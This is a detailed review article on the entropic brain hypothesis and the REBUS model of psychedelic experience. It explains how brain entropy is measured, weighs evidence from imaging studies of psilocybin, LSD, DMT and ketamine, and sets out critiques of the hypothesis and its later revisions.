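# The entropic brain hypothesis and the REBUS model of psychedelic experience

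## What does the entropic brain hypothesis claim, and how has the claim changed?

The entropic brain hypothesis claims that, within a certain range, the entropy of spontaneous brain activity (roughly, how unpredictable it is) corresponds to how rich or broad a person's experience feels. Deep sleep and anaesthesia fall at the low end. *The entropic brain* (2014), by Robin Carhart-Harris, Robert Leech and colleagues, took the psychedelic state as its model of the high end. Carhart-Harris, who was then at Imperial College London, has since revised the hypothesis twice. It also became the starting point for REBUS (Relaxed Beliefs Under Psychedelics), a 2019 model in which psychedelics weaken the brain's confidence in its high-level beliefs.

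The classic psychedelics are LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms), DMT and mescaline. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* (Swanson, 2018) lists the effects people report: sharper colours, surfaces that ripple, geometric patterns behind closed eyelids, stronger emotions and wandering thoughts. At higher doses, some people lose the sense of a boundary between themselves and the world, which is called ego dissolution. All these drugs stimulate the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein on the surface of neurons that responds to the chemical messenger serotonin. The receptor is densest in the association cortex, the regions that combine information from many sources, and sparsest in the primary motor cortex. That may be why the drugs affect thought and perception much more than movement.

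Researchers measure this in people in three main ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow or blood oxygen. It locates changes well but is slow, because blood takes seconds to respond to neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside it. Both track changes over milliseconds but locate the source of a signal less precisely than fMRI. Much of the research concerns the default-mode network, a set of connected regions that is active at rest and when people think about themselves.

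### What entropy measures

The word "entropy" comes from thermodynamics, but the hypothesis mostly uses the sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave it. Take a system with n possible states, and let pᵢ be the probability of finding it in state i. Its Shannon entropy, in bits, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will usually be right. For n possible states, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ n bits.

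The formula doesn't specify what counts as a state. This is obvious for a coin, but for a brain researchers have to choose. The states might be the strengths of a signal in one region, the sets of regions working together at a given moment, or the orders in which such sets follow one another. Each choice gives a different entropy, and these entropies don't necessarily rise and fall together.

### From blood flow to disorder

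The 2014 argument started from brain scans that had not been analysed for entropy. In the earliest study, the Imperial group injected 15 healthy volunteers with 2 mg of psilocybin over one minute while an fMRI scanner measured blood flow through the brain. The scans showed only decreases in blood flow. These occurred in high-level association cortex, including central parts of the default-mode network, and in the thalamus and putamen, two relay structures deep in the brain.

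Another 15 volunteers had the more usual kind of fMRI scan, which tracks blood oxygen. Again the signal only decreased, in much the same places. The scans also showed weaker coupling, meaning that activity in the parts of the default-mode network rose and fell together less closely. The hippocampus, a temporal-lobe structure important for memory, also became less coupled to the network.

In a later MEG study, also of 15 people, the brain's rhythms lost power across a broad band of frequencies. The volunteers whose alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles a second) lost the most power in the posterior cingulate cortex, a hub of the default-mode network, gave the highest ratings to the statement that they had felt their "self" or "ego" disintegrate. The drop in alpha power accounted for 66% of the variation in those ratings. That is a very large figure for a study of this size, and it comes from the questionnaire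 item with the strongest correlation out of 23, though the correlation remained significant after a strict correction for the number of items.

Carhart-Harris and colleagues drew from these results the general principle that psychedelics alter consciousness by disorganising brain activity. They acknowledged that "none of the analyses formally measured entropy", which matters because less blood, weaker rhythms and looser coupling could all occur in a brain that was merely quieter. So they went back to the blood-oxygen scans and calculated entropy in two ways.

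In one calculation, the researchers tracked the internal synchrony of nine standard networks by measuring how far the signals in each network strayed from its average at each moment. They sorted these values into equal-sized bins and used Shannon's formula to calculate entropy from the frequency of each bin. After psilocybin, entropy rose in the high-level association networks but not in the sensory and motor networks. Entropy did not change after placebo.

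This result is less independent than it looks, because the same networks had already shown more variance in their synchrony, and a quantity that varies more spreads over more bins. If the values follow a bell curve and the bins stay the same, doubling the width of the curve adds one bit of entropy, regardless of what else is happening in the brain. Carhart-Harris and colleagues themselves said that the match between the two results was unsurprising.

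The other calculation counted patterns of connection among four regions, the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner face of the frontal lobe) on each side of the brain. At every time point, the researchers drew a link between two regions if their coupling passed a threshold. Four regions make six pairs, each either linked or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and the entropy of the pattern at any one moment cannot exceed 6 bits. Under psilocybin, the volunteers' brains went through more of the 64 patterns than before the drug or after placebo, some patterns appeared only under the drug, and the sequence was harder to predict. This is much closer to the evidence required to support the hypothesis. But the researchers had picked these four regions because psilocybin was already known to make their signals more variable, and a later attempt to reproduce the result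 failed.

### Freud's ego and two kinds of consciousness

In the 2014 paper, Carhart-Harris and colleagues also tried to rescue part of psychoanalysis, drawing their account of the mind from Sigmund Freud. They divided consciousness into two modes. Secondary consciousness is the ordinary waking state of a healthy adult, who can reflect on thoughts and check them against reality. Primary consciousness is an older and looser mode, easily swayed by wishes and fears. They classed the psychedelic state as primary, along with dreaming sleep, the onset of psychosis and the "dreamy state" that some people with temporal lobe epilepsy have. They expected infants to experience something like primary consciousness, and suggested that archaic humans did too.

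The ego distinguishes the modes. In Freud's theory, the ego is both the sense of being a particular self and a part of the mind that restrains other processes. The 2014 paper locates it in the default-mode network. On this account, the network's coupling with the hippocampus and neighbouring regions limits their activity and so keeps entropy low. When psychedelics break the coupling, that activity is no longer restrained and the person regresses.

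Carhart-Harris and colleagues held that human brains have more entropy than those of other animals. They proposed that this entropy first expanded rapidly and then began to settle, with modern adults in the settling phase, so they did not claim that evolution has steadily made brains more orderly. None of this follows from the scans. Evidence that a drug loosens the default-mode network in adults does not reveal what it was like to be an archaic human, and the paper bases that half of the theory on Freud.

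### Just below the critical point

The rest of the 2014 theory borrows the concept of criticality from physics. A system is critical when it sits at the boundary between order and disorder. A common illustration is a network in which each active neuron sets off some average number of others. If that number is below one, activity dies out and the network is subcritical. If it is above one, activity spreads without limit and the network is supercritical. If it is exactly one, the network is critical, and bursts of activity come in all sizes, with no typical size. Larger bursts are rarer, and their frequencies follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of a burst is proportional to its size raised to a fixed negative power. Critical systems also pass through the greatest number of briefly stable states, and small disturbances can have large effects on them.

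Carhart-Harris and colleagues proposed that the ordinary waking brain lies slightly on the ordered side of the critical point and that psychedelics move it closer to that point. They placed depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction further towards order, with the mind stuck in a few entrenched patterns, which was how they explained why the drugs might help. They reasoned that criticality maximises the number of briefly stable states and that the brain on psilocybin shows more of these states than the ordinary waking brain, so it must be nearer to criticality. They added that people on psychedelics are known to be very sensitive to their surroundings, as one would expect of a critical system.

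The part of the claim about waking has some independent support. Atasoy, Roseman and colleagues (2017) note in *Connectome-harmonic decomposition of human brain activity reveals dynamical repertoire re-organization under LSD* that fMRI, EEG and MEG recordings all show power laws, mostly with small deviations towards order. The part about psychedelics is less well supported.

In a commentary on *The entropic brain*, David Papo (2016) objected that entropy measures randomness, whereas a brain is neither random nor regular. Television static, for example, has higher Shannon entropy than any film. In *The entropic brain today* (2026), Carhart-Harris adopts a pair of terms for this distinction: type 1 complexity, which is the same as Shannon entropy and is greatest for pure noise, and type 2 complexity, which is greatest for structured activity somewhere between order and noise. Criticality belongs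 with type 2. In these terms, Papo's complaint was that the 2014 paper measured type 1 complexity and drew conclusions about type 2.

Papo also thought the data too limited to show criticality. A critical system shows scaling, the same statistical pattern over short and long stretches of time, but the scans had only a few hundred time points. Greater variety doesn't show that a system has reached the critical point either, since the system could still be below it or already past it. The 2014 paper placed waking below the critical point and the psychedelic state at it, but Papo suggested that waking may be critical and the psychedelic state supercritical.

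Papo's last objection was that the 2014 paper contradicted itself by describing primary consciousness as both "suboptimal" and closer to criticality, which researchers usually value because it is optimal. According to *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* (2020), critical systems respond to the widest range of signal strengths, store the most in memory and transmit information best. This objection seems weaker than the others, because the 2014 paper already held that a brain slightly below criticality gives up some flexibility for better control and a firmer grip on reality. A state that is best for carrying information can still be poor for telling a wish from a fact. Still, Papo was right that the paper used "optimal" without saying for what.

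### Towards the critical point or away from it?

For some years, experimental results supported Carhart-Harris. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* (2023) found that the early results all seemed to show that psychedelics bring the cortex closer to the critical point than healthy wakefulness does. In the most cited of these studies, Toker and colleagues (2022) analysed MEG recordings and recordings from electrodes on the surface of the cortex. They found that under LSD the brain was closer to the "edge of chaos", the boundary between stable activity and activity in which tiny differences grow until it becomes unpredictable.

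A follow-up, *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024), ran the same sort of test on slow activity in the cortex and thalamus. Anaesthesia made this activity more chaotic, clearly in rats and less certainly in humans. Seizures made it rigidly regular. The psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT made activity in the cortex moderately more stable. This moves activity towards the boundary only if waking activity starts on the chaotic side, but the 2014 theory places it on the ordered side, so the result may support a different theory. The results of *Transient destabilization of whole brain dynamics induced by N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)* (2025) fit the original theory better. In a computer model of the whole brain, the parameter that governs the transition came closest to its critical value when the drug's effects peaked.

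Other studies suggest that psychedelics move the brain away from criticality. *LSD-induced increase of Ising temperature and algorithmic complexity of brain dynamics* (Ruffini, Damiani and colleagues, 2023) used a model that physicists devised for magnets. Each brain region is either "up" or "down" and may favour one of the two, and pairs of regions tend to agree or disagree. Temperature stands for disorder, so the higher it is, the less each region's state depends on the others. At a critical temperature, a magnet loses its overall order. *From microstates to macroscales* (2025), a review of such models, gives the details. The data came from 15 people, each scanned on LSD and on placebo, with the brain divided into 90 regions. LSD raised the temperature by about 6.6% on average, but the brain was already above the critical temperature on placebo, so LSD took it further away. If that is right,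 both parts of the 2014 claim are wrong, because the normal waking brain is not on the ordered side of the critical point and LSD does not bring it closer to that point. Carhart-Harris co-wrote the 2023 paper.

Irrmischer and colleagues (2025), in *DMT-Induced Shifts in Criticality Correlate with Self-Dissolution*, found that the alpha rhythm moved to a quieter, subcritical state under DMT, with higher entropy and lower complexity. The larger the shift, the more intensely people felt their sense of self break up. Irrmischer and colleagues also describe a move away from criticality, but to the subcritical side, whereas Ruffini and colleagues describe the brain moving to the disordered side.

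These studies need not conflict, because they measured different things. A brain's slow activity could conceivably approach the edge of chaos while its alpha rhythm loses structure. But "closer to criticality" would then be several claims, whereas the 2014 paper made only one.

In his 2026 restatement, Carhart-Harris more or less accepts this. He observes that researchers cannot agree whether to call the disordered regime "sub" or "super", and asks them to say which signature of criticality they mean and whether it went up or down. He concludes that psychedelics can increase some signatures and decrease others, and advises against committing to either view. This is sensible advice about method, but he has given up a prediction, since "closer to criticality-proper" was one of the numbered hypotheses in 2014. Oddly, his evidence for the hypothesis also includes findings, including those of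 Ruffini and colleagues, that psychedelics raise type 1 complexity and not type 2. These would have counted against the original theory, and count as support now because he has redefined the theory by type 1 alone.

### What the hypothesis says now

In 2014 the hypothesis was that the "quality" of a conscious state depends on the system's entropy, a claim so broad that it is hard to say what would refute it. Carhart-Harris narrowed it in *The entropic brain – revisited* (2018), where entropy indexes the "informational richness" of a conscious state, and only between upper and lower limits beyond which consciousness may be lost. He still held that psychedelics bring the brain closer to criticality, and used this to explain why mood and surroundings shape a trip so strongly. MEG recordings had shown in 2017 that Lempel-Ziv complexity, a count of the distinct patterns needed to rebuild a sequence,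 rises clearly under LSD, psilocybin and ketamine. From the 2018 revision on, EEG and MEG were preferred to fMRI for detecting the effect because of their fine time resolution.

By 2026 Carhart-Harris had also replaced richness with the "felt breadth" of a state, because some experiences feel vast but contain little. Examples include certain extreme states of meditation, near-death experiences, and above all high doses of 5-MeO-DMT, which people tend to describe as expansive, whereas ordinary DMT experiences are full of content. The change addresses a real difficulty, but it also makes the theory depend on a quality that people can report only by feel and that no experiment has yet cleanly separated from richness. Freud's ideas have almost disappeared from the theory. Carhart-Harris still admires depth psychology but leaves it to better-suited forums.

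He is also more modest about what kind of theory it is. He contrasts it with two prominent rivals that try to explain how brains give rise to experience: integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole, and global workspace theory, which ties it to the broadcasting of information across the brain. The entropic brain hypothesis, he writes, is descriptive. It matches a measurable property of brain activity to a property of experience, and he calls the relation between them "correlative". The philosophical position he finds closest is dual-aspect monism, on which mind and brain are two aspects of one underlying reality. Yet he adds that experience can causally lead physiology as well as follow it. This goes beyond description, because even a strong correlation between entropy and the felt breadth of experience would not show that experience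 can lead physiology.

The hypothesis has changed most in its starting point, the interpretation of a fall in blood flow under psilocybin. The Imperial group first interpreted this fall in thermodynamic terms. Blood seemed to be spreading out more evenly, as heat does in a closed system, and the busiest regions seemed to be shutting down. Carhart-Harris now thinks that psilocybin may simply have narrowed the blood vessels, and may even have briefly cut the usual link between blood flow and neural activity. He describes the main effect of psychedelics on the cortex as "excitatory dysregulation" rather than a shutdown.

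This does not refute the hypothesis. The loss of rhythmic power was measured with MEG, which does not depend on blood flow, and many later fMRI studies have confirmed that brain networks become less distinct from one another under psychedelics. But the two entropy calculations of 2014 used blood-oxygen signals, so a drug that acts on blood vessels could also have distorted their results. Evidence for the current version of the hypothesis therefore has to come from later measurements.

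Those measurements will be easier to interpret at low entropy than at high entropy. Carhart-Harris limits the claim to a "functionally relevant range" of entropy but gives no number for its upper limit. He suspects that high doses of 5-MeO-DMT raise the brain's entropy so much that the ego cannot survive, while experience continues and feels enormous. If someone found a state with still more entropy and hardly any experience, he could reply that it lay outside the range. Without an independent way to set the upper limit, it is hard to see what would count as a counterexample at high entropy.

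## Does measured brain entropy rise and fall with the breadth of experience?

Most of the evidence since 2017 rests on Lempel-Ziv complexity. To calculate it for a string of digits, start at the left and cut off the shortest piece that has not occurred earlier in the string. Repeat this until the string runs out, then count the pieces. Here are two strings of 16 digits:

0101010101010101 = 0 | 1 | 01010101010101

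0001101001000101 = 0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

The first string has 3 pieces. After the opening 0 and 1, every digit repeats the one two places back, so nothing new turns up and the whole remainder counts as one piece. The second string has 6 pieces, because new combinations keep appearing almost to the end. (The final 101 did occur earlier, but the string stops there.)

Shannon entropy ranks the strings in the opposite order if each digit counts as a state. The first string has eight 0s and eight 1s, which gives 1.00 bit per digit. The second has ten 0s and six 1s, which gives 0.95. Shannon entropy calculated this way ignores the order of the digits, whereas Lempel-Ziv complexity depends heavily on it. Two measures called "entropy" in this field can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

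The choice of algorithm also affects the result. A 1978 version compares each piece only with the pieces already cut off, not with the whole earlier string, and it cuts these two strings into 7 pieces each. The difference between them would reappear in longer strings, but brain recordings can be short, and researchers use both versions of the algorithm.

Researchers convert a brain signal into a string of 0s and 1s by taking its mean or median as a threshold and writing 1 when the signal is above it and 0 otherwise. *LSD reconfigures cortical dynamics through faster brain rhythms and increased fractal dimension* (2026), which describes this method, says the resulting count is "not an entropy measure per se". But for a long signal whose statistics stay the same, the count, suitably scaled, approaches the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next digit for someone who knows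 all the earlier ones. The measure works less well when the statistics change quickly. Carhart-Harris accepts that it suits fast-acting drugs such as DMT poorly, though he counts two DMT studies that used it among the replications of his hypothesis.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and coma

The evidence fits the hypothesis best when entropy is low. Scott and Carhart-Harris (2019), in *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, note that complexity is lower in non-REM sleep, anaesthesia, and disorders of consciousness such as coma than in normal waking. Carhart-Harris adds that entropy is lower in more severe disorders, and that it rose in patients who regained some consciousness.

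Ketamine is especially useful for testing this link because small doses have psychedelic-like effects and large doses cause unconsciousness. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Li and Mashour recorded EEG from 15 volunteers and found that complexity rose above baseline at doses too small to anaesthetise. In rats and cats, complexity falls again once the dose is large enough for anaesthesia.

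But a measure could separate conscious people from unconscious ones without tracking how broad their experience is. Dreaming is a better test of whether it tracks breadth, because people woken from the same stage of sleep sometimes report a dream and sometimes report nothing. Aamodt and colleagues (2022) concluded that complexity varies with the stage of sleep but "does not seem to track dream experience". A 2021 paper from the same group, however, had linked complexity to some aspects of dreams. Carhart-Harris cites the 2022 paper for the difference between sleep stages but doesn't discuss its result about dreams.

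Carhart-Harris discusses a woman in a minimally conscious state who received psilocybin mushrooms. Her brain entropy rose and she lifted both legs, which nobody had seen her do before, but her scores on standard assessments of consciousness did not improve. He suggests that her experience may have become richer without this showing in her behaviour, which is possible, but she could not report what she experienced.

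### Psychedelics and the waking brain

In *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin*, Schartner and colleagues (2017) found that complexity was higher on these drugs than in normal waking, where researchers had generally assumed it was highest. Complexity rose more in people who reported a more intense experience. According to *A unified model of ketamine's dissociative and psychedelic properties*, this link was strongest for ketamine. Ketamine mainly blocks a glutamate receptor and is not a classic psychedelic, so whatever the measure picks up does not depend on one receptor.

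The most detailed recent study is *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*, by Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026). They gave 1 mg of psilocybin, as a placebo, to 28 people who had never taken a psychedelic, and gave them 25 mg a month later. They recorded four minutes of eyes-closed EEG before each dose and about 1, 2 and 4.5 hours after it. The 25 mg dose raised Lempel-Ziv complexity at one and two hours, and the 1 mg dose had no effect.

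Volunteers with higher complexity on 25 mg tended to report more psychological insight the next day (a rank correlation of 0.59) and a larger improvement in well-being a month later (0.66). Well-being improved modestly on average, by 4.7 points on a scale from 16 to 80. In a further analysis, next-day insight accounted for part of the link between complexity and well-being.

These are strong correlations for a small exploratory study, and Lyons and colleagues had not preregistered their main hypotheses. Everyone also took the 1 mg dose first, so practice or familiarity could have affected some results. People who respond more strongly to the drug might also have higher complexity, more insight and a better month without the complexity causing anything. The study is a limited test of the entropic brain hypothesis because the volunteers rated only how intense the experience was, not how broad.

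Timmermann and colleagues (2023) came closest to a direct test by recording EEG and fMRI together in people on DMT. Carhart-Harris reports that the rise in Lempel-Ziv complexity correlated with ratings of the "richness" of conscious experience. That supports the 2018 version of the hypothesis more directly than the current one. To distinguish richness from felt breadth, he proposes comparing DMT with 5-MeO-DMT. The early recordings on 5-MeO-DMT are hard to interpret because they contain more fast activity, as the hypothesis would suggest, but also large slow waves.

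Ordinary surroundings also affect measured entropy. In a re-analysis of the 2017 LSD recordings, watching a film tended to raise entropy even on placebo, and LSD increased it most when people lay quietly with their eyes closed. While people watched the film, entropy no longer correlated with their ratings of the psychedelic experience. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* describes higher complexity in people whose minds wander more often. A wandering mind may well feel broader than one busy with a task, but confirming that would require asking people about their experience.

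### Fourteen measures on one set of scans

The fMRI evidence is much less clear. By 2026, 13 studies had used fMRI to look for effects of psychedelics on brain entropy. Together they used 14 different measures, many on the same few small sets of scans, and nobody had tested any of the measures on an independent group of people. McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested all 14 in *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy*.

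Their 28 volunteers took about 20 mg of psilocybin on average. The researchers scanned them once beforehand and several times over the next five hours, for a total of 121 sessions. At each scan, they asked how intense the experience was and took blood to measure psilocin, the active substance the body makes from psilocybin. They used the blood level to estimate how many serotonin 2A receptors the drug was occupying. A measure passed only if it correlated significantly with each of intensity, blood level and receptor occupancy. They then repeated the analysis with six other ways of cleaning the data and with a different map of brain regions.

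| Measure | What it is based on | Result with psilocybin (correlations in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic conditional correlation entropy | How much the coupling between regions varies over time | Rose in 35 of 36 network pairings (0.35 to 0.78) |
| Normalised global spatial complexity | How evenly activity is spread over separate spatial patterns | Rose (0.44 to 0.52) |
| Geodesic entropy | Numbers of steps between regions in a map of their couplings | Rose (0.23 to 0.39) |
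| Meta-state complexity | Switching between two broad brain states | Rose (0.20 to 0.33), but not significantly with blood level |
| Sample entropy | Irregularity of the signal in each network | Rose in 7 of 17 networks over 2 seconds, fell in 14 over 10 seconds |
| Temporal Lempel-Ziv complexity | Each region's signal over time | Inconsistent (0.17 to 0.30) |
| Spatial Lempel-Ziv complexity | The pattern across regions at each moment | No consistent effect |
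| Von Neumann entropy | Spatial patterns, calculated from whole regions | No consistent effect |
| Synchrony within networks | The network calculation of 2014 | No consistent effect |
| Four-region patterns | The 64-pattern calculation of 2014 | No consistent effect |
| Degree distribution entropy | How many couplings each region has | No consistent effect |
| Out-network connectivity entropy | Each region's couplings with other networks | No consistent effect |
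| Markov-rate entropy | Transitions among three coupling states | No consistent effect |
| Integration/segregation entropy | Time spent in more and less unified states | No consistent effect |

McCulloch and colleagues count the first five as consistent effects, which is a little generous. Meta-state complexity narrowly failed their own test, and the short-timescale rise in sample entropy persisted under only two of the six alternative ways of cleaning the data. Only three of the five (spatial complexity, geodesic entropy and sample entropy) replicate effects already reported in people under the influence of a psychedelic. The largest effect, in dynamic conditional correlation entropy, was new. The earlier study used that measure only a week and a month after psilocybin, and found no change.

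Both calculations from the 2014 argument failed. McCulloch and colleagues also doubt that the entropy values originally published for the four-region patterns are mathematically possible. Short scans limit these values to well below 6 bits. For example, a ten-minute scan cut into 100-second windows gives six observations, which cannot yield more than log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If they are right, the best early evidence for the hypothesis was numerically wrong as well as hard to repeat.

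The measures were also largely unrelated to one another. Spatial complexity and geodesic entropy both rose with psilocybin, yet they were negatively correlated across the 121 sessions. This can happen because people's brains differ for many reasons besides the drug, but it would be very odd if both measured a single quantity called brain entropy.

### Which entropy?

McCulloch and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether their results support the hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not specify a measure of entropy. Carhart-Harris, who had seen a preprint of their work, replies that this would be a problem only if all the measures were equally good at detecting the effect, which he says they are not. Because fMRI is slow, he expects it to detect entropy across space better than entropy over time. He points to spatial complexity and to two other spatial methods that McCulloch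 and colleagues did not test.

This advice may reflect a principle, or a choice made after seeing which measures worked. He has a good case that it is a principle for EEG and MEG, because he had already recommended Lempel-Ziv complexity in 2018, before most of the replications. His case is weaker for fMRI, because his 2026 advice came after both the 2023 preprint and the first study of psychedelics and spatial complexity, in 2024. The advice also doesn't fit the results very well, since the strongest effect was in a measure of change over time, and spatial Lempel-Ziv complexity showed no effect.

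One comparison suggests he may be right that fine spatial detail matters. Von Neumann entropy is almost the same calculation as spatial complexity, but it averages the signal over whole regions first, and it showed no consistent effect. He also reports a study, so far presented only at a conference, in which several volunteers spent up to nine hours each in the scanner on psilocybin. Spatial complexity in their fMRI scans rose along with Lempel-Ziv complexity in their EEG. If he now commits to these two measures, future studies can test the hypothesis in a way the first 13 could not.

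### Breadth or arousal?

Carhart-Harris points to stimulants as evidence that psychedelics don't raise entropy simply by making people more alert. Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that psilocybin raised spatial complexity and methylphenidate (Ritalin) did not, though McCulloch and colleagues count only six people in that study who took psilocybin. Murray and colleagues (2024) found no significant rise in Lempel-Ziv complexity after methamphetamine.

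In a larger study, *Psychedelics Distinctly Alter Brain Entropy and Complexity Compared to Psychostimulants*, Larsen, McCulloch and colleagues (2026) compared LSD, psilocybin and mescaline with MDMA and amphetamine, using fMRI data from 79 people in three placebo-controlled trials. Meta-state complexity, short-timescale entropy and dynamic conditional correlation entropy rose more on the psychedelics, but both groups of drugs raised Lempel-Ziv complexity and spatial complexity. So the fMRI measure that Carhart-Harris prefers may be less specific to psychedelics than the one that showed the strongest effect in McCulloch and colleagues' Copenhagen work.

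Caffeine raises sample entropy in fMRI scans, and McCulloch and colleagues suspect that their own result for that measure may partly reflect wakefulness. Stress and mania reportedly raise entropy as well. Carhart-Harris counts these among the "expanded" states that support his hypothesis, because he thinks adversity makes the brain flexible enough for rapid psychological change. The evidence is thin (one of the two mania papers he cites is about a single patient), but the reasoning is a bigger problem, because if a state such as panic counts as expanded because entropy rises in it, no high-entropy state could count against the hypothesis. To test it, people in these states would have to rate the breadth of their experience separately from how aroused they felt.

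In the study by Murray and colleagues, 26 micrograms of LSD raised complexity by about 12% in a group of 21 people without changing their scores on a questionnaire about altered consciousness, ScienceAlert reports. But the participants did report slightly more elation and anxiety, and Murray told Dolan (2024), in *Microdoses of LSD enhance neural complexity, study finds*, that the team had not asked about subtle changes, such as a sharper sense of smell. McCulloch and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the study as showing raised complexity without subjective effects.

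THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, is a more troublesome case. It altered consciousness in ways that Murray called psychedelic-like, but it did not raise complexity. Carhart-Harris presents this as evidence that the entropy effect is specific to psychedelics. He then cites an earlier study in which THC did raise complexity, and says this fits too because strong cannabis can feel psychedelic. Both claims can be true if the doses in the earlier study were effectively higher, but he needs to show that the experiences differed in breadth.

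### Muscles and neurons

EEG electrodes pick up muscle activity in the scalp, face and jaw as well as brain activity, which is a particular problem at high frequencies. Most of the entropy effect is at these frequencies, especially in the gamma range (above about 30 cycles a second). Lyons and colleagues filtered out everything above 45 cycles a second, removed noisy stretches by visual inspection and removed eye blinks with a statistical method, but they describe no step specifically for muscle activity. Carhart-Harris warns that filtering out high frequencies may hide the effect, but keeping them lets in more muscle activity.

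Muscle probably isn't the whole explanation. The 25 mg dose also weakened the alpha rhythm, and losing a strong regular rhythm makes a signal harder to compress. The null result for methamphetamine also suggests this, since stimulants can tense the jaw. Electrodes inside the brain largely avoid contamination from muscle, and in rats both psilocybin and DMT increase gamma power in the cortex, but power doesn't measure complexity. *Short- and long-term modulation of rat prefrontal cortical activity* (2025) found that psilocybin lowered the Lempel-Ziv complexity of neuronal firing in the prefrontal cortex. This doesn't refute Carhart-Harris's claim, which concerns the electrical fields of large populations of neurons, but it does mean that entropy can fall at one scale while rising at another.

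### The response to a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index measures how the brain responds to a disturbance, whereas all the measures above describe its spontaneous activity. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response with EEG and calculate how hard that response is to compress. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and also differs from place to place. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness requires both variety and unity. Its supporters use the index as a practical stand-in for integrated information itself, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain.

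Ort and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of measure on people who had taken psilocybin and found that Lempel-Ziv complexity at rest increased but the perturbational complexity index did not. Farnes and colleagues (2020) had reported much the same pattern with psychedelic doses of ketamine, so it is probably not specific to psilocybin.

Carhart-Harris takes this as evidence against integrated information theory. The index did not detect a dramatic change in consciousness that a simpler measure did, so he sees no sign that the theory's emphasis on integration explains anything extra. Another reading is that psilocybin makes brain signals more varied without making people more conscious. Researchers developed the index to tell whether someone is conscious at all, even if they cannot respond. People on psilocybin are as plainly conscious as sober people, so the index could reasonably give both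 the same score.

The second reading seems better, because the result counts against integrated information theory only if the psychedelic state is a higher level of consciousness, and neither measure can establish that. Carhart-Harris could accept this reading without losing much, since his hypothesis now concerns the felt breadth of experience rather than its level, but he would have to give up his argument against integrated information theory.

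## How does REBUS explain psychedelic experience, and how well has it been tested?

REBUS offers an explanation for why a wall seems to breathe on psilocybin, or why someone stops feeling like a separate person. Even a perfect link between entropy and the breadth of experience would not explain these effects. In *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019) combined the entropic brain hypothesis with predictive coding, an influential theory of perception, and the free-energy principle, Friston's broader theory of how living things resist disorder. They proposed that when psychedelics weaken high-level beliefs, signals that those beliefs normally suppress can reach consciousness. These beliefs need not be ones a person would put into words. They include the belief that walls keep still and the sense of being a particular person with a particular character.

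### Predictions, errors and precision

In predictive coding, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and sends that prediction down. The difference between the predicted and actual activity passes back up as prediction error, which the higher level uses to revise its expectations. In vision, low levels deal with edges and patches of light, and higher levels deal with whole objects. The highest levels deal with the self and the world in general.

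Errors do not all carry the same weight. An expectation that the brain holds before new evidence arrives is a prior, and its precision is the inverse of its variance. A precise prior is hard to shift, and precise evidence shifts a prior a long way. Suppose the brain expects some quantity to be 0, with a precision of 4, and the senses then indicate 10, with a precision of 1. If both follow bell curves, the updated belief is their average, weighted by precision:

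(4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / (4 + 1) = 2

If a drug lowers the prior's precision to 1, the same evidence gives

(1 × 0 + 1 × 10) / (1 + 1) = 5

The evidence is no stronger, but the belief moves more than twice as far. The prior is also vaguer. Its variance has risen from 1/4 to 1, which doubles the width of its curve and adds exactly 1 bit of entropy.

According to the free-energy principle, living things keep themselves in order by minimising a quantity called free energy, which here is roughly the mismatch between a belief and everything that bears on it. Leaving out terms that don't depend on x, the free energy of believing that the quantity is x is

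F(x) = ½ × 4 × (x − 0)² + ½ × 1 × (10 − x)²

When graphed, this forms a valley whose lowest point is at 2, the belief calculated above. Its curvature, which measures how sharply the sides rise, is the sum of the two precisions, 5. Relaxing the prior moves the lowest point to 5 and reduces the curvature to 2. In REBUS, psychedelics "flatten" the landscape in this sense, though Carhart-Harris and Friston have in mind many valleys, each a state in which the brain tends to settle.

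### From the receptor to the breathing wall

In REBUS, psychedelics act first on the serotonin 2A receptors of deep pyramidal cells, large neurons in the fifth of the cortex's six layers. In predictive coding, these cells encode expectations, while pyramidal cells nearer the surface pass errors upwards. Psychedelics make the deep cells more excitable, and they fire out of step with the rhythms around them, which would explain the weaker alpha rhythm. In a model fitted to MEG recordings of people on psilocybin, excitation in the fifth layer accounted for the loss of rhythmic power. Other experiments link alpha to the passing down of predictions, so Carhart-Harris and Friston infer that the expectations have lost precision and that the cells encoding them respond more to errors from below.

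The step from excitable cells to imprecise beliefs is the weakest. A cell that fires more readily may well respond more to incoming errors, but it might also send its own prediction down more strongly. The loss of alpha doesn't show which of these happens, because alpha also weakens when a resting person starts to look at something.

If the step holds, it would explain why a wall seems to breathe. Lower visual areas constantly send up signals that could mean movement. Normally the prior that walls don't breathe is so precise that it cancels these signals before anyone notices them. When that prior relaxes, V5, the part of the visual cortex that specialises in motion, interprets the signals as movement, and the wall seems to move. Carhart-Harris and Friston also treat the ego as a prior, a very high-level one encoded by the default-mode network, which dissolves when its precision falls far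 enough. They expect low doses to affect mainly vision and high doses to also affect beliefs about the self.

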